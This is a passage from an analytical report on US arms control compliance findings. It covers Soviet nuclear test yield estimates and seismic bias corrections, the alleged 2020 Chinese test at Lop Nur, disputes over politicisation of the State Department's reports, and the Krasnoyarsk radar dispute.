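An analyst using the Nevada formula would report a test at three times the legal limit, when the right formula for the site would put it just within the limit.

American analysts dealt with this by subtracting a *bias correction* from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula. Because the scale is logarithmic, the result is very sensitive to the size of the correction. For the same magnitude of 6.08, the published Nevada constants give these yields:

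| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 464 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 263 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 172 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 149 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 129 kilotons |

A change of 0.1 in the correction alters the estimated yield by about a third. The argument over Soviet cheating was largely about how big this correction should be.

### Choosing the correction

In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons. After the 150-kiloton test limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet explosions nonetheless began reporting yields well above the limit. President Carter's administration protested privately, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the charge.

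In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that a correction was needed. According to van der Vink and Paine, they recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and argue that the evidence available at the time supported at least 0.4.

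A cautious correction raises the risk of false accusations, though it may be sensible for a military planner who fears missing a violation. The reviewers had therefore in effect lowered the standard of proof before anyone chose the word "likely". In the worked example, a lawful test of 149 kilotons would still appear to be 263 kilotons.

Seismologists could check the correction with surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. Surface waves and P waves should give the same yield for the same explosion. When Evernden and Marsh compared 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Applying a correction of about 0.35 at the Soviet Arctic site and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk brought the two sets of estimates into good agreement.

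The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced estimates for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, made with a correction of 0.35. The estimates averaged 153 kilotons from P waves alone. Using surface waves as well, where possible, lowered the average to 150 kilotons and the highest single estimate from 176 to 161. The agency concluded that the whole pattern was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

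Some yield estimates were bound to exceed the 150-kiloton limit even if nobody cheated. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will push about half of the estimates above the limit. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and roughly as many American tests did when analysts measured them the same way.

Administration witnesses gave Congress a misleading account of this uncertainty. They said American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A country that wanted to cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and each further test would increase its risk of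 exposure.

The administration also pointed out that the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to about 6.2 a few years later. If the early tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it. But the Soviet Union might have started well below 150 kilotons, and some seismologists suggested that it had moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic.

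The critics, for their part, had not proved that every Soviet test was legal. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the biggest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They expected a seismological explanation, such as local rock properties, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his later article does not independently support it. His co-author worked for an environmental group that was running seismic stations around the Soviet test site. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's findings are more persuasive, because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union. Its internal studies found no evidence of cheating, and a Livermore official told the Senate in February 1987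 that the Soviets appeared to be observing a yield limit consistent with the treaty.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The planned yields were between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock, without relying on waves travelling through the Earth.

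Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so seismologists could compare the magnitudes from the two sites for tests in a known range of yields. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* reports that the results agreed with earlier estimates of the bias, of about 0.35. The seismologists had to assume that the yields were within the planned range, because neither government had published the exact figures. The experiment confirmed the geological explanation, but it could not measure the yield of every earlier Soviet test.

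It also showed how easily a measurement made in good faith can suggest a violation. *The Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX, the method the Reagan administration preferred to seismology, had put the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test was within the 150-kiloton limit. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet news agency TASS agreed and pointed out that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Both governments accepted in this case that a reading slightly above 150 did not prove cheating.

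American officials took longer to make the same allowance for earlier Soviet tests. In 1987 they said they were reviewing their methods but that the "likely violation" finding stood for the time being. Burns told Congress in June 1988 that the evidence for the finding had become stronger. In February 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty's 1990 protocol then allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests on site and to record them at three seismic stations inside the other country.

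### Did stated confidence match the outcome?

The finding on chemical, biological and toxin weapons is easier to judge as two charges. Moscow eventually confirmed two of the resulting eight, those about the biological weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar. The charge about nuclear tests is as close to refuted as such a charge can be, because the estimates behind it used too small a correction. The toxin charge remains contested, though most of the physical evidence is against it.

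The other four findings had no comparable resolution. Few people doubted that the Soviet Union had encrypted data from its missile tests or left details out of its notice for the Zapad-81 exercise, and the remaining question was how strictly to read the rules. Washington raised the SS-X-25 charge from a "probable" violation to a plain one as the missile entered service, but this was still its own judgement. The SS-16 finding stayed at "probably". After Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986, his officials stopped examining the SALT II questions in the body of their reports.

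The grades were a useful guide in two cases. The administration was right about the radar, which it said was "almost certainly" a violation, and wrong about the nuclear tests, which it graded "likely", apparently its weakest grade. But it gave its strongest grade, an unqualified accusation, to both the biological weapons programme, which was real, and the toxin attacks, for which the evidence was poor. A reader who trusted unqualified accusations more than hedged ones would have misjudged the most serious charge, that the Soviet Union had helped to kill people with banned weapons.

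Four charges with reasonably clear outcomes are too few to show whether the grades were reliable in general, but they do show two sources of error that the wording concealed. Officials put the biological programme and the toxin attacks into one finding, so the strength of the first charge made the second look stronger. On the nuclear tests, they admitted that their measurements were uncertain but did not disclose in the public text that they had chosen a correction that made Soviet explosions look larger.

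## Intelligence as evidence for a public finding

Before accusing another country of breaking an agreement, American officials have to establish what the country did and decide whether the agreement prohibited it. Intelligence agencies supply most of the facts and state how sure they are of them. The U.S. Department of State says in the 2024 edition of its report that it contributes policy advice and legal expertise.

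The June 2020 finding on Chinese nuclear testing combined the two kinds of work. China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, and its last acknowledged test was in 1996. The finding listed heavy activity at the Lop Nur test site in western China, extensive digging, chambers for containing explosions, and frequent interruptions in the data from Chinese monitoring stations, none of which is a nuclear explosion. Officials judged them against the "zero-yield" standard, which forbids even a very small self-sustaining nuclear reaction, and concluded only that they raised concerns about China's adherence. Christopher Ford, who helped prepare that edition, reproduces the finding in an essay on later accusations (Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*).

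The text described zero yield as the standard that the United States, Britain and France observed, and did not claim that China had accepted it. According to Spring and Dodge, the department had acknowledged in the 2012 edition that other governments' definitions of a testing moratorium were unclear and that it judged those governments by the American definition. There is a good argument for holding China to the zero-yield standard because, as Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the treaty's negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. But in May 2019 General Robert Ashley, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China had joined Russia in weakening a joint statement that would have confirmed this understanding. If so, China may have been avoiding the commitment rather than breaking it, and better pictures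 of Lop Nur could not show which it was doing.

Intelligence agencies sometimes make such judgements themselves instead of leaving them to lawyers. In June 2019 Ashley's agency publicly described China's activities as inconsistent with commitments made by the United States, Britain and France. This was an odd judgement about adherence because it compared China's conduct with other countries' promises.

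### What the intelligence chief's agreement covers

The Director of National Intelligence must concur in the annual report, at the end of what Ford calls a painful clearance process between agencies. Concurrence gives readers some assurance that the State Department has not invented facts or claimed more certainty than the intelligence chief would accept, but the intelligence can still be wrong. The mistaken estimates of Soviet nuclear tests came from the Air Force's monitoring centre, so an intelligence chief who relied on the centre would have endorsed them.

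Concurrence is also a weak check on how the department selects and presents cases. An intelligence chief may find every sentence accurate and still have little say over which cases the department puts first or how much space it gives them.

The rule also applies only to the annual report. In February 2026, a US under secretary of state accused China in a speech of having conducted a nuclear test, and the statute did not require anyone's concurrence for the speech. Intelligence officials may well have cleared it, but the public has no formal assurance that they did. The previous year's compliance report had not mentioned Chinese testing, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

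### The disclosure problem

A government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it was collected. The accused country can then encrypt a signal, move an activity underground or look for the informant. If the government withholds the evidence, everyone else has to take its word. American delegates faced this choice in 1975, when they needed Washington's permission to tell their Soviet counterparts even the approximate frequency of a Soviet radar.

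The U.S. Department of State acknowledged in the 2020 edition that many compliance concerns rest on highly classified information. It puts some findings only in the secret versions, so readers of the public text cannot tell how many violations the United States believes it has found.

Governments have several partial ways to support a public finding with secret intelligence. Classified annexes inform only the congressional committees. Private briefings reach allies, and evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile helped the United States win NATO's support for its finding under the INF Treaty. Allies with their own satellites and analysts can check what they are told, while others see only what the accuser chooses to show them.

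*Selective declassification* means publishing part of the evidence and keeping the rest secret. The published part can reach everyone, but officials choose it partly because it is safe to release, and the safest evidence is often the least conclusive. Outsiders may reasonably find the published case weak even when the secret case is strong, and they can't distinguish this from a situation where the government has no secret case.

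A government can also give its intelligence to a third-party body, which can investigate without publishing the source. For *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson collected data on the intelligence that governments had given the International Atomic Energy Agency and examined all the known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency improved its ability to protect secrets, and that there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

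The increase in sharing fits the idea that fear of exposure had been holding governments back. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to intelligence alone, because the agency also gained other powers. From 1997, for example, it offered states an additional protocol that gave its inspectors wider access to information and sites. Carnegie and Carson also point out a drawback of the arrangement. A country with good intelligence gains quiet influence over an international body, because it decides which suspicions the inspectors hear about.

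Carnegie and Carson's earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), questioned the usual view that exposing a violation helps by shaming the violator and deterring others. It argued that exposure can also encourage violations, because other countries learn that a rule is weaker than they thought or that a rival has become more dangerous. A government that wants the rule to survive may therefore keep quiet about a violation, even by an adversary. Carnegie and Carson built a formal model of this decision and tested their argument against American records on nuclear proliferation.

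The American reporting law makes it harder for the government to stay silent about violations, but Carnegie and Carson's research suggests that silence can sometimes protect an agreement. Their evidence comes from nuclear proliferation, where exposing one country's programme can frighten several neighbours. Exposing a late notice of a military exercise would probably have a smaller effect.

### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

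On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a United Nations-backed forum in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by *decoupling*, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. Diplomatic sources told Liang that the State Department briefed the Chinese, Russian and some allied embassies on the speech the same day.

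DiNanno gave no evidence. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the test, according to KRDO. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw released some details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, and that there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He estimated the nuclear yield at about 10 tons, assuming the explosive was in direct contact with hard rock.

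Six days later, in Geneva, he was less emphatic. He called the event a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signals were not typical of mining, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fine Day Radio.

The station in Kazakhstan, PS23, belongs to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network (Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). Yeaw could therefore cite its data without revealing anything about American sensors, but other people could also examine the data.

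#### What the monitoring organisation recorded

Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the CTBTO, which runs the network, responded to DiNanno on the day of his speech (CTBTO, 2026). He said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. He also said that the network could detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more. The United States was alleging something smaller, so his statement did not rebut the allegation, although some readers thought it did.

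After Yeaw gave a time for the event, the CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that its network had recorded two very small events at 9:18 GMT, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. His two statements are consistent with each other, and neither confirms nor contradicts the American charge.

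The second event complicates Yeaw's account of a single explosion. A pair of shocks can come from an underground explosion followed soon afterwards by the collapse of the cavity it left, but also from ordinary earthquakes, as Richard Stone explained in *Science* (excerpted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake*). A collapse should happen where the explosion did. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, which would count against a collapse if they were accurate, but analysts cannot locate such weak signals precisely.

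#### Outside assessments

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, a pattern that explosions tend to produce. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Connecticut Public (2026)).

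CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that satellite images showed nothing to support or disprove the charge. It also lists a magnitude 4.1 event from public geological databases that occurred the same day, about 200 km from the test site and 80 minutes after the disputed signal.

The seismologist Ivan Kitov used a more sensitive method, searching three days of data for signals shaped like those of known events in the region. This can reveal events about ten times weaker than standard processing can. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reported 30 possible events across a wide area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. Kitov used only the date, not the time Yeaw had given, and analysts had not reviewed his automatic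 results. Still, his search shows that weak signals are common in the region, so the American case depends heavily on Yeaw's claim to have excluded mining.

#### How large an explosion could the signal hide?

Yeaw's figure of 10 tons assumes that the explosion was not decoupled, although DiNanno had accused China of decoupling its tests. To estimate the yield of a decoupled explosion, an analyst multiplies the apparent yield by the factor by which the cavity weakened the signal. Kitov gives factors for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions. Liang gives factors for larger cavities, taken from a 2012 study by the American National Academies of Sciences.

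| Setting | Signal weakened by a factor of | Actual yield behind a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with hard rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Long cavity, similar to a tunnel | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 | Up to 700 tons |

China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, so the third row best fits the accusation, and it does give a yield in the hundreds of tons. But the arithmetic shows only that the accusation is physically possible. The signal does not show which row applies, or whether there was an explosion at all. The National Academies warned that anyone attempting such a test could not be sure how much a cavity would weaken the signal. Kitov adds that vaporised material can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

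Even proof of an explosion would not show that it was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of similar strength can produce much the same seismic waves. The United States used this similarity on 30 September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

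#### The evidence nobody has published

Ford finds the accusation highly credible, mainly because of what DiNanno and Yeaw said about Chinese preparations. A seismometer cannot detect a plan to test at hundreds of tons, so the officials must have had other intelligence. Ford recalls that in 2020 the published sentences on China were all he and his colleagues "had permission to say", and that the report referred readers with clearance to a classified annex. Officials had finished clearing that text before 22 June, so it could not have included the alleged test.

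Ford has held several of the government posts that deal with such evidence, including the one DiNanno holds now. He has also supported small American nuclear tests for years, and the accusation strengthens his argument for them. His experience is a good reason to believe that secret evidence exists, but outsiders can't use it to judge how good that evidence is.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the charge "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Ambassador Shen Jian told the conference in Geneva that China had never violated the treaty. The suspicion about Washington's motives had some basis, although a charge published for political reasons can still be true. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before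 making his accusation. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

China could make its denial easier to believe by allowing seismic equipment closer to its test site. Yeaw said that during negotiations Beijing had refused to allow it as close as the United States does near its own site in Nevada. On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty might also settle a case like this, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

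The United States and China have no joint commission for nuclear testing, so they have used ordinary diplomacy. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed confidential talks in which American officials raised their doubts about Chinese testing, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The two sides met on the margins of multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and the Americans asked China to answer the accusation (Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*). CNN reported in October that China had also suggested that each side visit the other's nuclear facilities, and that they had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents (CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026)). Such visits might build confidence, but touring a laboratory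 would not show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

### Are the reports politicised?

Critics on the right and the left have accused administrations of shaping the compliance report to suit their policies. Heritage Foundation analysts thought President Obama's officials were too soft on Russia because they wanted arms control to succeed, while the Federation of American Scientists thought President Trump's officials were too eager to find cheating because they wanted to leave treaties.

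#### The 2012 report

Spring and Dodge complained that the department had reached few firm conclusions in 2012 and had omitted several Russian issues. It did not discuss possible Russian violations of the INF Treaty or small Russian and Chinese nuclear tests, although a bipartisan commission had referred to the tests in 2009.

Later events partly support Spring and Dodge on the INF Treaty. In July 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated it with a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials later said Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s. But Spring and Dodge had named a different missile, the R-500. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on “Adherence to and Compliance* (2019) reproduces extracts from the 2019 edition in which the department explicitly distinguishes between the two. The omission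 in 2012 might have been political, or officials might still have been working out what they were seeing. The department says its efforts to resolve the violation began in May 2013.

Spring and Dodge (2012) criticised the American self-assessment more sharply. The United States had missed its April 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, and in *The Folly of the State Department’s Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* they accused the administration of covering up its noncompliance. The department had a technical defence that year, because the report covered 2011, before the deadline. But in the 2020 edition it still declared the United States compliant with all its obligations, then explained a page later that the country could not meet the original deadline because Congress had changed the law on how to destroy the weapons. The other treaty members had adopted a decision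 on extended deadlines, and the United States reported its progress under it. Even so, American officials probably would not have accepted a change in domestic law as an excuse from Russia.

#### The 2019 dispute over Iran

In April 2019, Reuters reported that intelligence officials and some State Department staff thought the department's new compliance report slanted its assessments of Iran. The department put an unclassified version on its website, removed it and then restored it. In May, the Democratic chairmen of three House committees asked Secretary of State Mike Pompeo whether political appointees had disregarded or distorted intelligence.

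The subject was sensitive because the intelligence chiefs had told the Senate in January that Iran was not carrying out the main activities needed to make a nuclear weapon, and Trump had publicly called them naive. The dispute shows that requiring concurrence does not prevent quarrels over emphasis. A report can accurately describe old nuclear files and current research and still give readers the impression that Iran is building a bomb.

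The department later made this mistake less likely by clearly separating its description of Iran's conduct from its discussion of a possible future violation. The 2024 edition, published under President Biden, first described Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium, then stated that Iran was not doing the key work on a weapon, and only then explained that making one would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

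#### The 2020 report

In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticised the next edition, finding little public evidence behind its passages on nuclear testing. The department assessed that Russia had conducted experiments that produced a nuclear yield, but admitted that it did not know how many, "if any", self-sustaining experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. It said of China only that it could not rule out activities inconsistent with the moratorium.

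The federation also objected to what the department chose to cover. Officials added more than three pages on whether Russia had kept promises both countries made in 1991 and 1992 to reduce their shorter-range nuclear weapons. They did not mention that a planned new American sea-launched missile would break one of the American promises.

The federation was right that the public could not check the accusations. That alone does not show political bias, because an honest official protecting a source would also have to leave the evidence out. The selective treatment of the 1991 and 1992 promises is better evidence of bias, since the American missile plan was public and mentioning it would have endangered no sources.

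#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the report can point first to its caution. Some newspapers announced in April 2020 that the United States had caught China testing, but as Loftis (2020) pointed out in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, the published summary made no such finding. It expressed only "concerns", and officials who were simply building a case against China would hardly have stopped there.

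New administrations have also repeated the main accusations. The Biden administration's first report, in April 2021, still accused Russia, China and Iran of failing to comply fully with nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). This makes it unlikely that Trump's appointees had invented the accusations. It is weaker evidence that they were true, because both administrations depended on the same agencies and the same secret sources.

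The best evidence for the defence is a finding the Trump administration had no political reason to want. In 2020 its officials were criticising New START's verification rules and refusing to commit to extending the treaty, yet the State Department certified that Russia was complying with it. The federation called it bizarre to undermine the one treaty Russia was keeping, but the certification also shows that the drafters did not fit every conclusion to the policy. Outsiders who cannot see the secret evidence can reasonably trust a finding more when it was inconvenient for the government that published it, which the 2026 accusation against China was not.

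## Three disputes pursued in public and in a commission

A public finding, accurate or not, may also affect private talks about the same dispute. Critics think it harms them because, once a government has announced a violation, its delegates find it harder to accept an innocent explanation or a partial remedy, and the other side's delegates cannot quietly change a practice without appearing to confess. In the critics' view, delegates who used to solve problems together begin to accuse and defend instead. In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard similarly argues that press allegations of Soviet cheating between 1981 and 1985 made it harder for the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss those allegations usefully.

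Supporters of publicity reply that a government that has broken a treaty on purpose will stop when the violation puts at risk something it wants, such as a new treaty, and not because a diplomat complains in private. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, credit persistent American pressure for much of the one clear success, the Soviet decision to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy and doubt that the ABM Treaty did much for American security.

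If the critics are right, a commission should work better before a finding is published than after, when sessions would lapse and delegates would stop offering explanations. If the supporters are right, the accused state would deny complaints while they were private and make concessions once they were published.

In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf (2019) doubt that the choice of channel matters most. They think a dispute ends well if both governments want arms control to continue, and badly otherwise.

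### Krasnoyarsk: complaint and denial, 1983 to 1985

American intelligence discovered the radar in July 1983, a year or more after construction began. According to former Soviet officials, planners had first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where the radar would have been legal. Building on permafrost and supplying a remote station would have been expensive, so they moved the project south. Koch and colleagues report that the planners knew the new site broke the treaty but expected Washington to regard this as a technical violation.

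The discovery soon leaked, so the dispute was partly public even before the government published a finding. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* described the satellite photographs and complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent" about Soviet cheating.

Within a few months of the discovery, the American commissioner in Geneva, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty and asked for construction to stop until they had settled the matter. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft. Ellis answered that it could not follow those spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. Soviet delegates also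 argued that nobody could judge the radar's compliance before it began to operate.

*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), an article in *The Washington Times*, made this exchange public in August 1985. Administration sources had given the newspaper the secret version of Reagan's 1984 report, which quoted both commissioners. The critics are right here that a national report can damage a commission through its secret version too. A delegate who expects his words to end up in the other side's report, and then in a newspaper, has good reason to say less.

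But Starodubov had rejected the complaint before the administration published its finding on 23 January 1984, so the finding cannot have caused the denial. The administration then hardened its wording. A year later, Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* dropped the words "almost certainly", and his officials added a warning that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. In December 1985 they wrote that the violation went to the heart of the ABM Treaty.

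The radar's location and direction had been plain from the start, so new facts explain little of this change. The administration later said that the lack of any credible alternative explanation had strengthened its view of the radar's purpose. The talks in Geneva contributed to that conclusion, because Ellis tested the Soviet explanation in detail there and found that it did not fit the radar's position.

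### The commission under Reagan

The commission did less under Reagan than in the 1970s, but it kept working. Duffy and Loukiantzev describe 1981 to 1987 as a period with more controversy over old agreements than progress towards new ones, though they still count the commission among the bodies that had dealt with such problems productively.

The commission's best result in those years concerned a practice that Reagan had publicly condemned. In his message of 1 February 1985, he said the Soviet Union had probably broken the rule against testing air defence and missile defence equipment at the same time. In June the two sides reached a common understanding on operating the two kinds of equipment simultaneously. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) cites a report on it in *Science*, headlined "Agreement Breathes New Life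 into SCC". The headline suggests that observers had thought the commission was nearly dead. Reagan's public accusation had not prevented its delegates from agreeing on a rule four months later.

The rule applied only while a long-range missile or an interceptor was in flight, and the Americans remained worried about other cases, such as the use of missile defence radars during launches of air defence missiles. In December 1987 Reagan's officials were still reporting a probable violation. In this case the commission did useful work despite the publicity, contrary to the critics' prediction, but its technical agreement did not end the argument.

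After Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in May 1986, his government agreed to a special session of the commission that July to answer Soviet questions about the decision. Djerejian (1986) said in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* that the United States also expected to discuss Soviet noncompliance there.

### Krasnoyarsk: bargaining and admission, 1985 to 1989

From January 1985 ministers and heads of government gradually took over the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March, and in private he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, seem to have stopped claiming that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. They began to bargain instead. The price they asked changed over the next four years:

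| Date | Soviet offer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | The United States stops building new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England |
| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | None |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar | The United States promises to observe the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research | The buildings stay |
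| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar | None |

The Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some technical merit, according to Podvig and Woolf, because neither radar stood on the edge of American territory. The Americans replied that they were only modernising radars that the treaty had exempted. The 1987 pause in building the Krasnoyarsk radar meant little, because the radar had looked complete from the outside since 1986, as the White House (1987) told Congress, and satellites could not see whether work continued indoors. The Soviet side was also using publicity by July 1988, when Viktor Karpov, the foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, announced to reporters in Moscow an offer to dismantle the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

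#### The 1987 visit

On 5 September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the radar. The visitors thought it was an early-warning radar, poorly suited either to directing a missile defence or to tracking objects in space. They acknowledged that its position conflicted with the treaty's rules but thought it was too far from finished to count as a violation yet.

The visitors rejected both the Soviet explanation and the Pentagon's fear that the radar would run a nationwide missile defence. Reagan (1987) told Congress in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* that the visit had not changed the American assessment, but it gave the public independent evidence for the first time. A former Soviet delegate to the commission told Podvig that his side had also had to concede there that the radar would be bad at tracking objects in space. Moscow's public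 defence of a weak explanation had encouraged outsiders to check it.

#### Refusing new treaties

Both houses of Congress had voted on the radar before the visit. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called on Moscow to dismantle it. In May the House voted 416 to 0 to declare that it violated the treaty. These votes mattered in Moscow because any new treaty would need the Senate's consent.

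The administration was less consistent about its threat. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones. On 2 December he reported that the radar violation continued, but six days later he signed the INF Treaty with Gorbachev. A Soviet official could reasonably have concluded that the administration would not enforce the condition.

Washington took a firmer position in 1988, before a conference that the ABM Treaty required every five years. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, contains Reagan's instructions to his delegates. They were to say that the radar made it impossible to conclude any agreement on strategic weapons or on defence and space. They were also to reject any exchange involving Thule and Fylingdales, and to accept no joint statement unless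 Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar. START was still three years from signature, so Washington gave up much less by refusing to conclude it than it would have by abandoning the INF Treaty.

The same instructions are the best evidence for the critics. The delegates were to state the American position "but refrain from entering into negotiations" on the outstanding issues, and to avoid technical discussions and any close examination of the treaty's articles. They were to tell the Soviet side that the commission didn't need to hold its second session that year, although Washington might agree to an autumn session on other complaints if Moscow first agreed to dismantle the radar.

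In 1988 the Americans would discuss only the violation, which left a gap in the treaty unrepaired. The 1972 negotiators had not settled how to tell an early-warning radar from one that tracks objects in space, and the Soviet side had used the gap. The Soviet delegates wanted to classify radars by their technical characteristics, but the Americans had orders to refuse. In September the American delegation in Geneva argued in a telegram that leaving the criteria undefined had given Moscow its "cover story" and would invite the same dispute again (Foreign Relations of the United States' *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*). The commission had repaired a similar gap in the SA-5 dispute of the 1970s with the agreed statement of 1978.

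#### Whether to go further

Some officials wanted Reagan to declare a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend the treaty. Government agencies favoured doing so by three to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988), and twenty senators, including Bob Dole, signed a letter asking for the declaration. Supporters argued that if this administration could not call such a clear case a material breach, no later one would dare to do so in a doubtful case.

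Opponents pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a paper that set out their reasoning (Powell, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). If the president declared a material breach and then did nothing, Moscow might see weakness. Congress might also suspect he was looking for a way out of the treaty and pass laws to keep him in it.

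The Pentagon then considered other responses, including keeping old missile submarines in service, deploying 50 more Minuteman missiles and building a limited missile defence. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, reported that none of the options met all his department's criteria and that all had limited military use. He thought the refusal to conclude new treaties was already a "most fitting political response" (Carlucci, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant*). Reagan wrote in his diary two days before he left office in January 1989 that there was no time to change the charge to a material breach (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Editorial Note*).

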